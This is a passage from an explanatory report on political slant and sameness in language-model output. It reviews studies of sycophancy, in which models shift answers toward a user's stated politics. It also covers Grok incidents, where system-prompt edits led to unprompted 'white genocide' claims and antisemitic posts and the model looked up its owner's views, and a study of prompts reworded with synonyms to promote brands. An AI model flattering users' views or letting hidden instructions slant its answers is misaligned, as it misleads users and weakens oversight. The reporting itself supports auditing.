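The template comes from a user who wanted to know the essence of marriage. With the new filler, the question describes the war as a Russian invasion, which is accurate but emphasises Russia's responsibility. A response that explains the invasion and calls it a breach of international law will probably get a 1 for mostly supporting Ukraine. If 79% of the responses got a 1 and the rest a 0, the average would be 0.79, as in the table.

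The generated prompt concerns a 1994 agreement under which Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances. A model can explain this in a few factual sentences, which the judges would probably score 0. The average of 0.06 would result if 3 of 50 responses got a 1.

These prompts differ in subject as well as phrasing. Replacing "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" with "the war in Ukraine" would test the phrasing alone, though the milder version omits who invaded whom. A question about the Budapest Memorandum is much easier to answer without taking a side on the war. Another generated prompt, "What was the Kyoto Protocol?", is also easier to answer without taking a side, and such questions could make a model look more neutral than it would in an essay on climate policy.

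The comparison is even less equal for writing requests because Chalkidis instructed Claude to make the neutral ones ask for balanced text, which the templates generally do not. Part of the drop from 1.56 to 0.06 on climate change may therefore be due to GPT 5.4 mini following a request for balance. The templates probably exaggerate the model's default lean on this topic, but the generated prompts may hide some of it.

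IssueBench's own issue names may have similar effects. The issues GPT-4o-mini favoured most consistently included "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability", names that already sound desirable. The issues on which it was most consistently neutral included "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI", which suggest discussing both sides. There are exceptions, as the models tended to oppose the death penalty even though the prompts asked about its ethics. Testing several neutral names for each issue would show how many of the default stances depend on the wording.

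### Who seems to be asking

A prompt may also suggest something about the person who wrote it. A model's tendency to adjust its answers to the views it attributes to the user is called sycophancy. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether this affects models' answers to political questionnaires. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass Test and questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Some prompts began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", others began with the same sentence but with "progressive Democrat", and others had no introduction.

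On the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, the researchers checked whether each model's answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents. For 30 of these questions, they also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear.

| Stated identity | Answers closer to Democrats | Model expected the person to want the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
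| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

All six models moved from the Democratic to the Republican side when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. Sampling had little effect, since the pattern was the same at temperature 0 and in repeated runs at temperature 1.

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that political audits partly measure sycophancy. When the person asking didn't introduce themselves, the models usually identified them as a researcher or pollster and predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer. The left-leaning results of such audits could then reflect sycophancy toward a supposedly left-leaning academic.

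Other results from the same study make this explanation less convincing. When the models rated the supposed asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, close to the midpoint. Presenting the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers slightly to the right, less than a tenth as far as presenting the asker as a conservative Republican did. If the lean came mainly from trying to please academics, it should have shrunk considerably for a retiree. The models may also have assumed that the asker wanted whatever answer the models considered correct.

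The introduction is ambiguous too, since a model could take "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed but argue that it can't be the only cause. They also regard the left lean under standard conditions as real. Their strongest result is that this lean doesn't predict what a model will write for a user who mentions being a conservative.

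### What remains of a model's own stance

Chalkidis's results at first seem to contradict this. GPT 5.4 mini shifted towards users' views mainly when they were on the side it already leaned to. When requests for information or an opinion presupposed that immigration was beneficial, its responses moved 0.78 to 1.62 points in that direction. When they presupposed that it was harmful, the responses were at most 0.42 points on the restrictive side. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, by contrast, the models moved much further to the right than to the left.

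The starting points explain part of the contrast. On the survey questions, 70% to 77% of the answers were already closer to Democrats, so there was little room to move further left. On immigration, GPT 5.4 mini's answers to neutral questions were close to the middle, with equal room to move either way. They still moved less readily towards restriction, which suggests a lean that the neutral questions didn't show.

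The two studies also used different user messages. One stated who the user was, while the other built a political claim into the request, which a model might dispute. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effects of identity and opinion separately on 13 models, which commented on news events in up to 200 words. Some models responded more to a description of the user's political group and others more to a stated opinion, and sensitivity to one did not necessarily predict sensitivity to the other. When the prompt included both, the response usually shifted by less than the sum of their separate effects.

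A single score for a model's politics is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questions and the supposed user. The direction of a lean is more stable on some issues. For example, GPT 5.4 mini favoured urgent climate action for all three kinds of neutral request, with both templated and generated prompts, though the size of the lean ranged from 0.06 to 1.63. No study has yet repeated IssueBench's essay requests on current models with several neutral names for each issue, so it is unclear how many of the 2024 defaults remain.

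The model's default lean matters most when a prompt contains no information about the reader. If a company generates 10,000 blog posts from one template, the model can't adapt them for conservative or progressive readers, so both groups get posts with the same lean.

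## Instructions the user did not write

A chatbot's system prompt works much like a template for blog posts, with the user's message in the slot. Because the same text precedes every conversation, adding one sentence can affect every answer without anyone retraining the model. If the new sentence raises the share of favourable essays on the tourist tax from 60% to 65%, about 50,000 more essays in a million will be favourable, but no user can tell whether it changed theirs.

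Two examples come from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can mention Grok in a post and get a public reply. Changes to the instructions behind those replies caused scandals in May and July 2025, and xAI later published explanations.

### South Africa in unrelated answers

xAI said that somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorisation in the early hours of May 14 (*xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, The Decoder, 2025). The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (quoted in IT-Online). Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about sports, software or scenery. In *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, Nolan and Smith (2025) describe a user who asked how often the television company HBO had changed its name.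 Grok answered the question and then, without any transition, added a paragraph about attacks on South African farms.

Aric Toler, a New York Times journalist, was the first to spot the pattern, according to Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About White Genocide*. Gizmodo reproduced it by asking "is this true?" in reply to a comedy writer's old post about a puppy. Many of Grok's replies later disappeared from X. By the next day, the problem seemed to be over, and Grok's replies described the genocide claim as "widely debunked".

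xAI did not disclose what exactly had changed, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* points out. Grok itself told Nolan and Smith that its creators had directed it to accept the genocide as real. That is weak evidence, because a model can invent an explanation as easily as any other text. The HBO answer doesn't fit the explanation well either, since it mentioned that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime.

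In a similar episode in February, a prompt change briefly blocked Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, where programmers share code and its revision history. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists two further measures: stricter checks before an employee can change the prompt, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

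### Three lines about tone

According to PolitiFact, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt over the July 4 weekend: to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Users soon complained of a shift to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Grok told one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental".

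A second change followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when a code update accidentally restored a set of old instructions for 16 hours, according to the timeline quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI paused Grok's replies on the evening of July 8 and later removed the old code. In its apology, reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI thanked the X users who helped identify the problem.

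To find the cause, xAI ran experiments that included ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see what changes. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes the three lines that the company blamed. They told Grok to:

- speak bluntly, even if this offended "politically correct" people
- match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering
- write as a human would and hold the reader's interest

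None of these lines mentions Jews, Hitler or any policy. According to xAI, they made Grok put an engaging answer ahead of its other values and reinforce any leaning a user had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread. The instruction to match the tone would probably do little harm under a post about a puppy, but under an extremist post it made the model write similar material. The same instruction could therefore slant replies differently in different conversations, and someone testing the prompt on a few ordinary posts could easily have missed the problem.

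Willison had at first suspected the two published lines from the holiday weekend, which look more political. He passes on an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a system prompt at all, since small prompt changes don't push other models into Nazism. xAI maintained that the fault was independent of the underlying model. Its experiments can show that the three lines triggered the posts, but they don't show that a differently trained model would have reacted the same way.

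### Shifts too small to report

Both incidents were easy to notice because a single reply was enough to suggest that something was wrong. A question about HBO, for example, should never lead to an answer about South African farms. The replies were also public, so strangers could compare them. In private chats, each user would have seen only one odd answer.

A shift from 60% to 65% in favour of a tourist tax is much harder to detect. By a standard calculation, someone would need about 1,470 essays each from before and after the change to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Once the prompt has changed, they would also need the old one to generate more essays for the first group.

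When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". WUSF (2025) reports that Musk was displeased and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern of Musk's. Both answers are opinions that people hold, so a reader who saw only the second would have little reason to suspect an edit.

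The New York Times measured such shifts by asking Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey organisation. xAI had published its past prompts, so reporters could ask the same questions with each one. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes one question, which asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose without neutral statistics when given the May 16 prompt, but answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents when given the July 6 prompt, which allowed politically incorrect claims.

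By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). These shifts would partly cancel out in an average over all 41 questions. A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, which suggests that much of the slant came from the prompt.

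xAI kept changing the instructions during this period. It temporarily withdrew the permission to be politically incorrect after the Hitler posts, added a warning on July 11 against blindly trusting mainstream media, and restored an earlier prompt with the permission on July 15. Two people who asked the same question a week apart could therefore get different answers for reasons that neither of them knew.

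### The same identity in two places

System prompts can also contain information about the user. A security researcher whom Willison quoted in 2024 found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if such information comes from the developer or the user.

They used 50 descriptions of people, covering ethnicity, politics, religion, union membership, health, and sex and sexual orientation. In one version, the system prompt described the user, for example as a Christian. In the other, the user's message began with "I am" and the same description. For every combination of user and group, they asked six models to write 200 words about the group at temperature zero, which gave 50 × 50 = 2,500 texts per model for each version.

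A classifier then scored how negative each text was. For each described group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score across the 50 kinds of user from the highest. If a text about centrists scored 0.7 when the model wrote it for a socialist and 0.1 when it wrote for a centrist, and all others lay in between, the range was 0.6. They averaged these ranges over the groups and subtracted the user-prompt result from the system-prompt result:

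| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

A positive number means that the descriptions depended more on the user's identity when it was in the system prompt. The number was positive for every model except GPT-4o-mini, and the difference was greater in each developer's larger model. With the identity in the system prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told a socialist that centrists help preserve economic inequality and worker exploitation, and told a nationalist that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction" to defend the nation's values. When the users introduced themselves, both got nearly the same bland description of people in the middle of the political spectrum.

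However, the two versions differed in more than position. The system prompt also instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. Some of the gap may come from that instruction, which a fairer test would have put in both versions or in neither. The measure also depends on the two most extreme of 50 scores, so one unusual text can widen a group's range considerably. The experiment is better evidence for the effect of a typical line of personalisation than for the effect of position alone.

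When the researchers only hinted at the identity, by mentioning what the user liked, did and valued, the differences were smaller. They were 0.109 and 0.166 for the two Claude models, and −0.041 and 0.042 for the Gemini models.

Neumann and colleagues also had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and disaster aid. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant cases A, C, B, D and wrote in a stereotyped dialect. When the user stated the same identity, it ranked them A, B, C, D and wrote in standard English. Only one of the six pairs of cases, B and C, changed order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

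Whether the information about the user was in the system prompt or the user's message had no consistent effect on the rankings. When the identity was explicit, putting it in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline in five of the six models. When it was only hinted at, the larger models' rankings changed more if the hints were in the user's message. A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, so a few changes of rank may have nothing to do with the user.

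### Prompts suggested to the user

Users may also send a prompt that someone else wrote. Many chatbots suggest questions to click on, and some websites offer collections of ready-made prompts. *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky et al., 2025), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, examined what happens when the supplier of such a prompt words it to promote something.

The researchers wrote 524 prompts that asked for a product recommendation or an opinion, such as who was the most influential US president. They then replaced a few words in each with synonyms to favour a particular brand, person, party or country. Six small open models answered each prompt 1,000 times, and the researchers counted how often the chosen name appeared in the first 64 tokens.

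The largest increase was 78.3 percentage points, but the average ranged from 0.43 to 2.05 points for brands and from 0.26 to 1.68 for the societal topics, depending on the model. These averages exclude names that the original prompt almost never produced or produced more than half the time. Decreases on some prompts may have cancelled out increases on others, so a typical change could be larger than the average suggests. Even so, most synonym choices probably give a chosen name little advantage, though someone who can test many wordings may find a few that give it a large one. Lower temperatures made the manipulation more successful, which is consistent with how they amplify a small lead in probability.

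In the most extreme case, paraphrasing the whole request made even more difference. One model mentioned Instant Pot in 0% of its answers to one request for a pressure cooker and 100% of its answers to another. But one request emphasised durable construction and the other mentioned preset programmes and a digital display, so the two buyers may have wanted different things.

To find out whether people noticed the synonyms, Lin and colleagues recruited 845 people in the United States. Each saw one prompt, either original or altered, and one full answer to it. They then named the brand they would choose:

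| Product | Chose the promoted brand, original prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| Internet provider | 23.9% | 39.1% |
| Parcel delivery | 10.6% | 41.4% |
| Games console | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| Investment platform | 14.1% | 40.3% |
| Laptop | 5.3% | 7.1% |

The increases for internet providers and laptops could be due to chance. The researchers picked prompts for their large effects, so the table shows what a successful manipulation can do. An average change of wording would have a much smaller effect.

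Participants also rated the prompts and answers for clarity, usefulness and anything that stood out. Of 48 comparisons between the original and altered versions, 42 were statistically equivalent and two were inconclusive. Three of the other four favoured the altered version, and in the fourth, people found the altered console prompt less clear. Nobody saw both versions side by side, so the study shows only that an altered prompt doesn't look suspicious by itself, which is how a user who clicks on a suggestion would see it. People might still spot the difference if they could compare the two.

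### A slant with and without an instruction

Without a political instruction, a model still has its own lean, like the default stances that IssueBench measured. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, a Yale-led experiment published in *PNAS Nexus*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) compared how political instructions and the model's own lean affect readers. They had 1,912 people in the United States read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and of a 1968 student campaign for universities to teach the histories of people of colour.

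Each participant read summaries from one of four sources: Wikipedia, GPT-4o with a default prompt, GPT-4o with a liberal perspective, or GPT-4o with a conservative one. The default prompt gave the model the role of a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, the researchers gave the model opinions from survey data to adopt. All the summaries were factually accurate, so they differed in framing and emphasis. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

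| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The differences come from unrounded averages. All three were statistically significant but small. A difference of 0.1 would result if one reader in ten moved by one point. Shu and colleagues attribute the shift from the default summaries to latent bias, a slant already in the model, and the shifts from the political versions to prompting bias. By subtraction, the liberal instruction added about 0.1 to the default, while the conservative one lowered it by 0.21. The conservative summaries therefore moved opinions further from the default than the liberal ones, but about half of that movement only cancelled the model's existing lean.

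This separation depends on Wikipedia as the baseline. If its summaries lean slightly to the right on these events, or have a drier style, the default summaries would look more liberal than they are. The default prompt also gave the model the role of a historian, though the liberal framing persisted when the researchers tried a simpler system message without that role. GPT-4o also tended towards the same framing in tests on similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots.

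The evidence that the latent slant changed opinions is weaker than the evidence that the liberal instruction did. The default summaries had no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and an additional analysis moderately supported the absence of an effect in each group. A small effect is harder to detect in smaller groups, but these results leave room for doubt about the overall difference of 0.1. The liberal version shifted all three groups by about 0.2, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

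### What a published prompt shows

Publishing system prompts lets outsiders see which instructions a company chose and, if it keeps a dated history, when they changed. This is how the Times could test Grok's old prompts. But it only works if the published text matches the prompt in use. Willison found that xAI's published history did not include the line about offending people who are politically correct, which xAI blamed for the July posts. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended publishing each new version automatically.

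Someone who reads the complete prompt still can't always predict how the model will behave. Soon after its release in July 2025, Grok 4 began to search for Musk's posts before it answered some controversial questions. No line in its prompt told it to, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. SpaceDaily reports that Grok checked his posts when a user asked whether it supported Israel or Palestine. In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok referred to Musk for some questions but not for most. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for those of its company or owner. To fix this, xAI added a line to the prompt that required "independent analysis".

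In July 2026, xAI published the code of Grok Build, its programming assistant, after users discovered that the tool could upload entire folders from their computers. The code includes the system prompts, but Willison notes that xAI released it as a single version with no record of earlier ones. Without that history, outsiders can read and test the current instructions but can't repeat the Times's before-and-after comparison.

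Many people also use models through other companies' products, and those companies add their own instructions. Neumann and colleagues point out that each party may see only what it contributed, so a model developer's complete published prompt may still not show everything a particular user's model receives. Microsoft's suggested system prompt for businesses tells the model to decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". Neumann and colleagues want audits of AI systems to include system prompts, but an auditor would need the cooperation of every company that added instructions.

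## Many essays with few distinct arguments

An accurate essay can still leave out most of the arguments people make about an issue. If a model leaves out the same arguments every time, readers get a slanted selection, even when its essays are evenly split between for and against. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this by comparing essays by people with essays by five models on the same questions.

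### Two collections of public debates

The human essays came from Room for Debate, a New York Times series that ended in 2018, and from the magazine Boston Review. In each Times debate, several invited writers answered one question, and each Boston Review forum published commissioned replies to a lead essay. The researchers used 1,039 essays from 195 Times debates (median length 352 words) and 448 replies from 61 forums (median length 1,150 words). They left out questions whose answers change quickly, because the models wrote their essays years after many of the people wrote theirs.

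The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7, all at temperature 1. In the basic test, the prompt contained only the debate question. Each model wrote as many essays on a Times question as there were human writers, and the researchers picked one representative main argument per model.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument and a list of supporting reasons from every essay. It then compared arguments from the same debate in pairs and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels counted as a match. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand, and each agreed with the model on whether the arguments matched in 93% of the pairs.

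An argument is unique if no other argument in its group matches it. Because large groups offer more chances of a match, the researchers calculated the expected share of unique arguments in samples of equal size:

U = average over i of C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number that match argument i, m is the sample size, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose two of nine writers make the same argument. If a sample of five includes one of them, the chance that it leaves out the other is C(7, 4)/C(8, 4) = 35/70, so each of the two counts as half unique.

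In the Times debates, 65.3% of the humans' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The figures for Boston Review were 78.6% and 18.4%. The models may have read many of these debates in training, so the researchers also looked at the six most recent forums, which were published too late for at least some of the models to have seen them. The figures for those forums were 84.0% and 35.6%.

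Two features of the comparison probably widen the gap. A representative argument leaves out a model's less common answers, so a random essay from each model might have shown more variety. Editors also chose the human writers, presumably to get different views, and nine people picked at random might have repeated one another more.

### Are Americans too obsessed with cleanliness?

Nine people answered this question in the Times. The table lists some of the main arguments and how many writers or models made each one. The last column comes from a second test, in which the researchers asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible.

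| Main argument | People (of 9) | Models, question only (of 5) | Models asked for variety (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep essential hygiene, but give up the pursuit of total sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach and enforce hand washing, which saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The obsession has 19th-century social origins, and advertising sustains it | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, which causes misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
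| Rigid control of suburban life is futile, and peace comes from accepting mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is a search for the sacred, not just a matter of psychology | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Extreme cleanliness gets in the way of human connection | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans are dangerously inconsistent between private and public places | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The models' shared answer is sensible, and two of the people gave it too. But it is advice on how clean to be, which is only one way to read the question. The arguments about history, other cultures and religion address why people care so much about cleanliness, and the models leave them out when the prompt contains only the question.

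In other debates, asking the models for variety did not restore the missing arguments. On Silicon Valley's influence in Washington, all five models produced the argument that technology experts would modernise public services but could threaten democratic accountability. Human writers also objected to the industry's lack of demographic diversity and to its lobbying for more H-1B visas, which let US companies hire skilled foreign workers. No model used either objection as its main argument, even when the researchers asked for variety.

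### The same reasons for the same conclusion

People who reach the same conclusion may have different reasons. To test this, Kim and colleagues took 16 Times debates in which at least three people and all five models shared a main argument. In these essays, 41.0% of the human supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models' reasons. When only equivalent reasons counted as a match, the figures rose to 94.9% and 60.6%. The percentages depend heavily on how strict the matching is, but the gap between people and models is over 30 points either way.

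The models' reasons also tended to be more general than people's. One person cited Hurricane Sandy as evidence of poor flood protection, and another wanted bicycle lanes physically separated from cars. The models more often wrote that "research indicates" something, or recommended a broad reform. Their essays were also more alike in structure. In the Times set, the models followed a supporting paragraph directly with a proposal 29.4% of the time. People did so 12.3% of the time and more often continued with further support.

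A third test also gave the models a person's main argument, an anonymised biography and a description of the tone. When one model wrote on behalf of different people, an average of 18.4% of its reasons were unique. This is relevant to the objection about the editors' choice of writers. If the human essays varied only because the writers had different backgrounds, supplying those backgrounds should have closed more of the gap, although a short biography leaves out much of a person's experience.

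### What a request for variety recovers

Asking models for essays that differed as much as possible made the main arguments more varied. The share of main arguments that were unique within a model's own set ranged from 45% for GPT-5.5 to 82% for Gemini, compared with 61.9% for the human essays.

However, they often varied in other ways. Each model produced only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models produced 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments made by several people but only 67.8% of those made by one person. About 40% to 52% of each model's arguments matched none of the human arguments.

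An argument missing from the human essays may still be a good one. A Times debate had about five writers on average, and someone elsewhere has probably made many of the models' additional points. But a user who asks a model for varied arguments to learn what people think about an issue will get a list that lacks many of the arguments these writers made and includes others that none of them did.

### Why random sampling doesn't help

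Sampling changes the wording of an essay much more easily than its main idea. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from fiction, printing three of the answers to a request for a short story that starts with "Without a goodbye." In all three, a woman called Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam notices what she left behind. She has left a note on the fridge in one story and a half-read book in another.

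If a model can choose between two equally suitable words at 50 places in an essay, the essay has 2^50 possible versions, or about a quadrillion. A program could write 10,000 different versions that all make the same argument. A few of the words may be forking tokens, which redirect the text, but most are not.

Rare arguments also reach few readers. If an argument has a 1% chance of appearing in an essay on the tourist tax, a batch of 20 essays has an 82% chance of not containing it. A batch of 10,000 would include it about 100 times, but if each essay goes to a different town, readers in about 9,900 towns won't see it.

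Raising the temperature is a limited way to add variety because it also makes unsuitable tokens more likely, as Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. In the 14 models they tested, a few suitable tokens tended to hold most of the probability, and many other suitable tokens ranked lower, mixed in with unsuitable ones. Suppose that one token has a probability of 97%, 20 good alternatives have a combined probability of 2%, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens have a combined probability of 1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the combined probability of the good alternatives to 9% and that of the nonsensical tokens to 46%.

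Top-p and top-k can't separate good continuations from nonsense, because any cutoff that excludes the nonsense also excludes some good continuations. These losses compound over a text. If the cutoff keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the good texts remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied tokens rather than arguments, and used a model to judge which continuations were suitable, but their result explains why GPT-5.5 repeatedly chose Valparaíso when they asked it for a random city.

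### A preference for the typical

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to preference training, a late stage in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. If the raters reward typical text as well as good text, the score for an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + α log p₀(y | x)

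where p₀ is the probability of the answer before this training and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. (The full formula also includes a noise term.) Training then produces new probabilities proportional to

p₀(y | x)^γ × exp(quality(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where β controls how closely the model has to stay to its earlier behaviour. If all the answers are equally good, only the first factor matters, and it works like a temperature of 1/γ. For example, if three equally good arguments start at 50%, 30% and 20%, a γ of 3 changes them to 78%, 17% and 5%. Setting the temperature to 1 afterwards leaves these new probabilities as they are.

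To check whether α is positive, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model was used to measure typicality. But typical answers may also be clearer, so some of this preference could be for quality that the correctness ratings didn't capture.

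Kim and colleagues found a similar preference in six automatic evaluators, including two trained on human preferences. Within a debate, all six favoured human essays with a common main argument over those with a unique one more often than not, although the result for one evaluator was not statistically significant. Using such evaluators in training could make models' arguments even more uniform.

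Preference training can't be the whole cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of one model's poems after each stage of training. Diversity fell from 45.4% before any of the later stages to 20.8% after the model had learned from example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss came before the stage their theory describes. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that learning from examples can raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data.

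### Asking for answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a prompt change they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five stories, each with its probability, instead of one. Asking for one answer tends to produce the most typical one, but asking for a set with probabilities should produce a typical set, which is more varied. Users can also ask for answers with a probability below, say, 10% to get more unusual ones.

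With this prompt, the opening "Without a goodbye" led to stories about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song. Across poems, stories and jokes, diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with an ordinary request. After preference training, the model in the poem test kept 66.8% of its original diversity with verbalized sampling and 23.8% without it.

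The probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. People rated the variety of pairs of texts from 1 to 4:

| Request | Jokes | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1.83 | 1.90 | 2.74 |
| Five answers | 2.93 | 2.07 | 2.76 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 3.01 | 2.39 | 3.06 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for five jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities helped little on simple questions with many correct answers. When the instructions were in the system prompt, GPT-4o covered 77.6% of the correct answers with verbalized sampling and 76.3% with a plain request for all of them, within a limit of 100 answers. Putting the plain request in the user's message instead raised coverage to 92.8%.

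Zhang and colleagues did not test argumentative essays. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who also asked models for a whole varied set at once, but without probabilities. With this request, each model produced about half of the human arguments.

### Is time always a river?

Similar claims about shorter texts have met with more criticism. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated texts score near 0. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time,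 Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it looks, because two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. Answers to different requests have a typical similarity of only about 0.11. Even when answers to the same request expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

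The metaphors did not form two groups either. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models and had another model record what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%, and some answers made several comparisons. In 2,150 of the original study's answers, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The correction therefore makes the river look even more dominant, with a variety of rare alternatives. But time shows this pattern more strongly than most topics, as it was among the least varied of the 12 they tested.

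Neither study compared the models with people, who have also described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. *Argument Collapse* avoids this problem, at least for its Times essays, which date from 2018 or earlier.

The re-evaluation also tested a small change of wording. *Artificial Hivemind* gives the prompt as "Write a metaphor about time", but the models had received "Write a metaphor involving time". Schaeffer and colleagues sent both versions to 13 models. One grouping method found ten groups of answers with either wording. When the researchers pooled all the models, the answers to "involving" were slightly more varied. Their effective rank, roughly the number of independent ways in which the embeddings differ, was 3.4 to 4.6 higher. Individual models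 showed no shift of that size. The researchers didn't count how often each metaphor appeared in this test, so it is unclear whether "involving" changed the share of river metaphors.

Asking for originality had a much larger effect. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images raised the average effective rank across the 12 topics from 43.7 to 120.2. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Much of the increase in effective rank apparently came from more varied language.

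### Chatbots and web search

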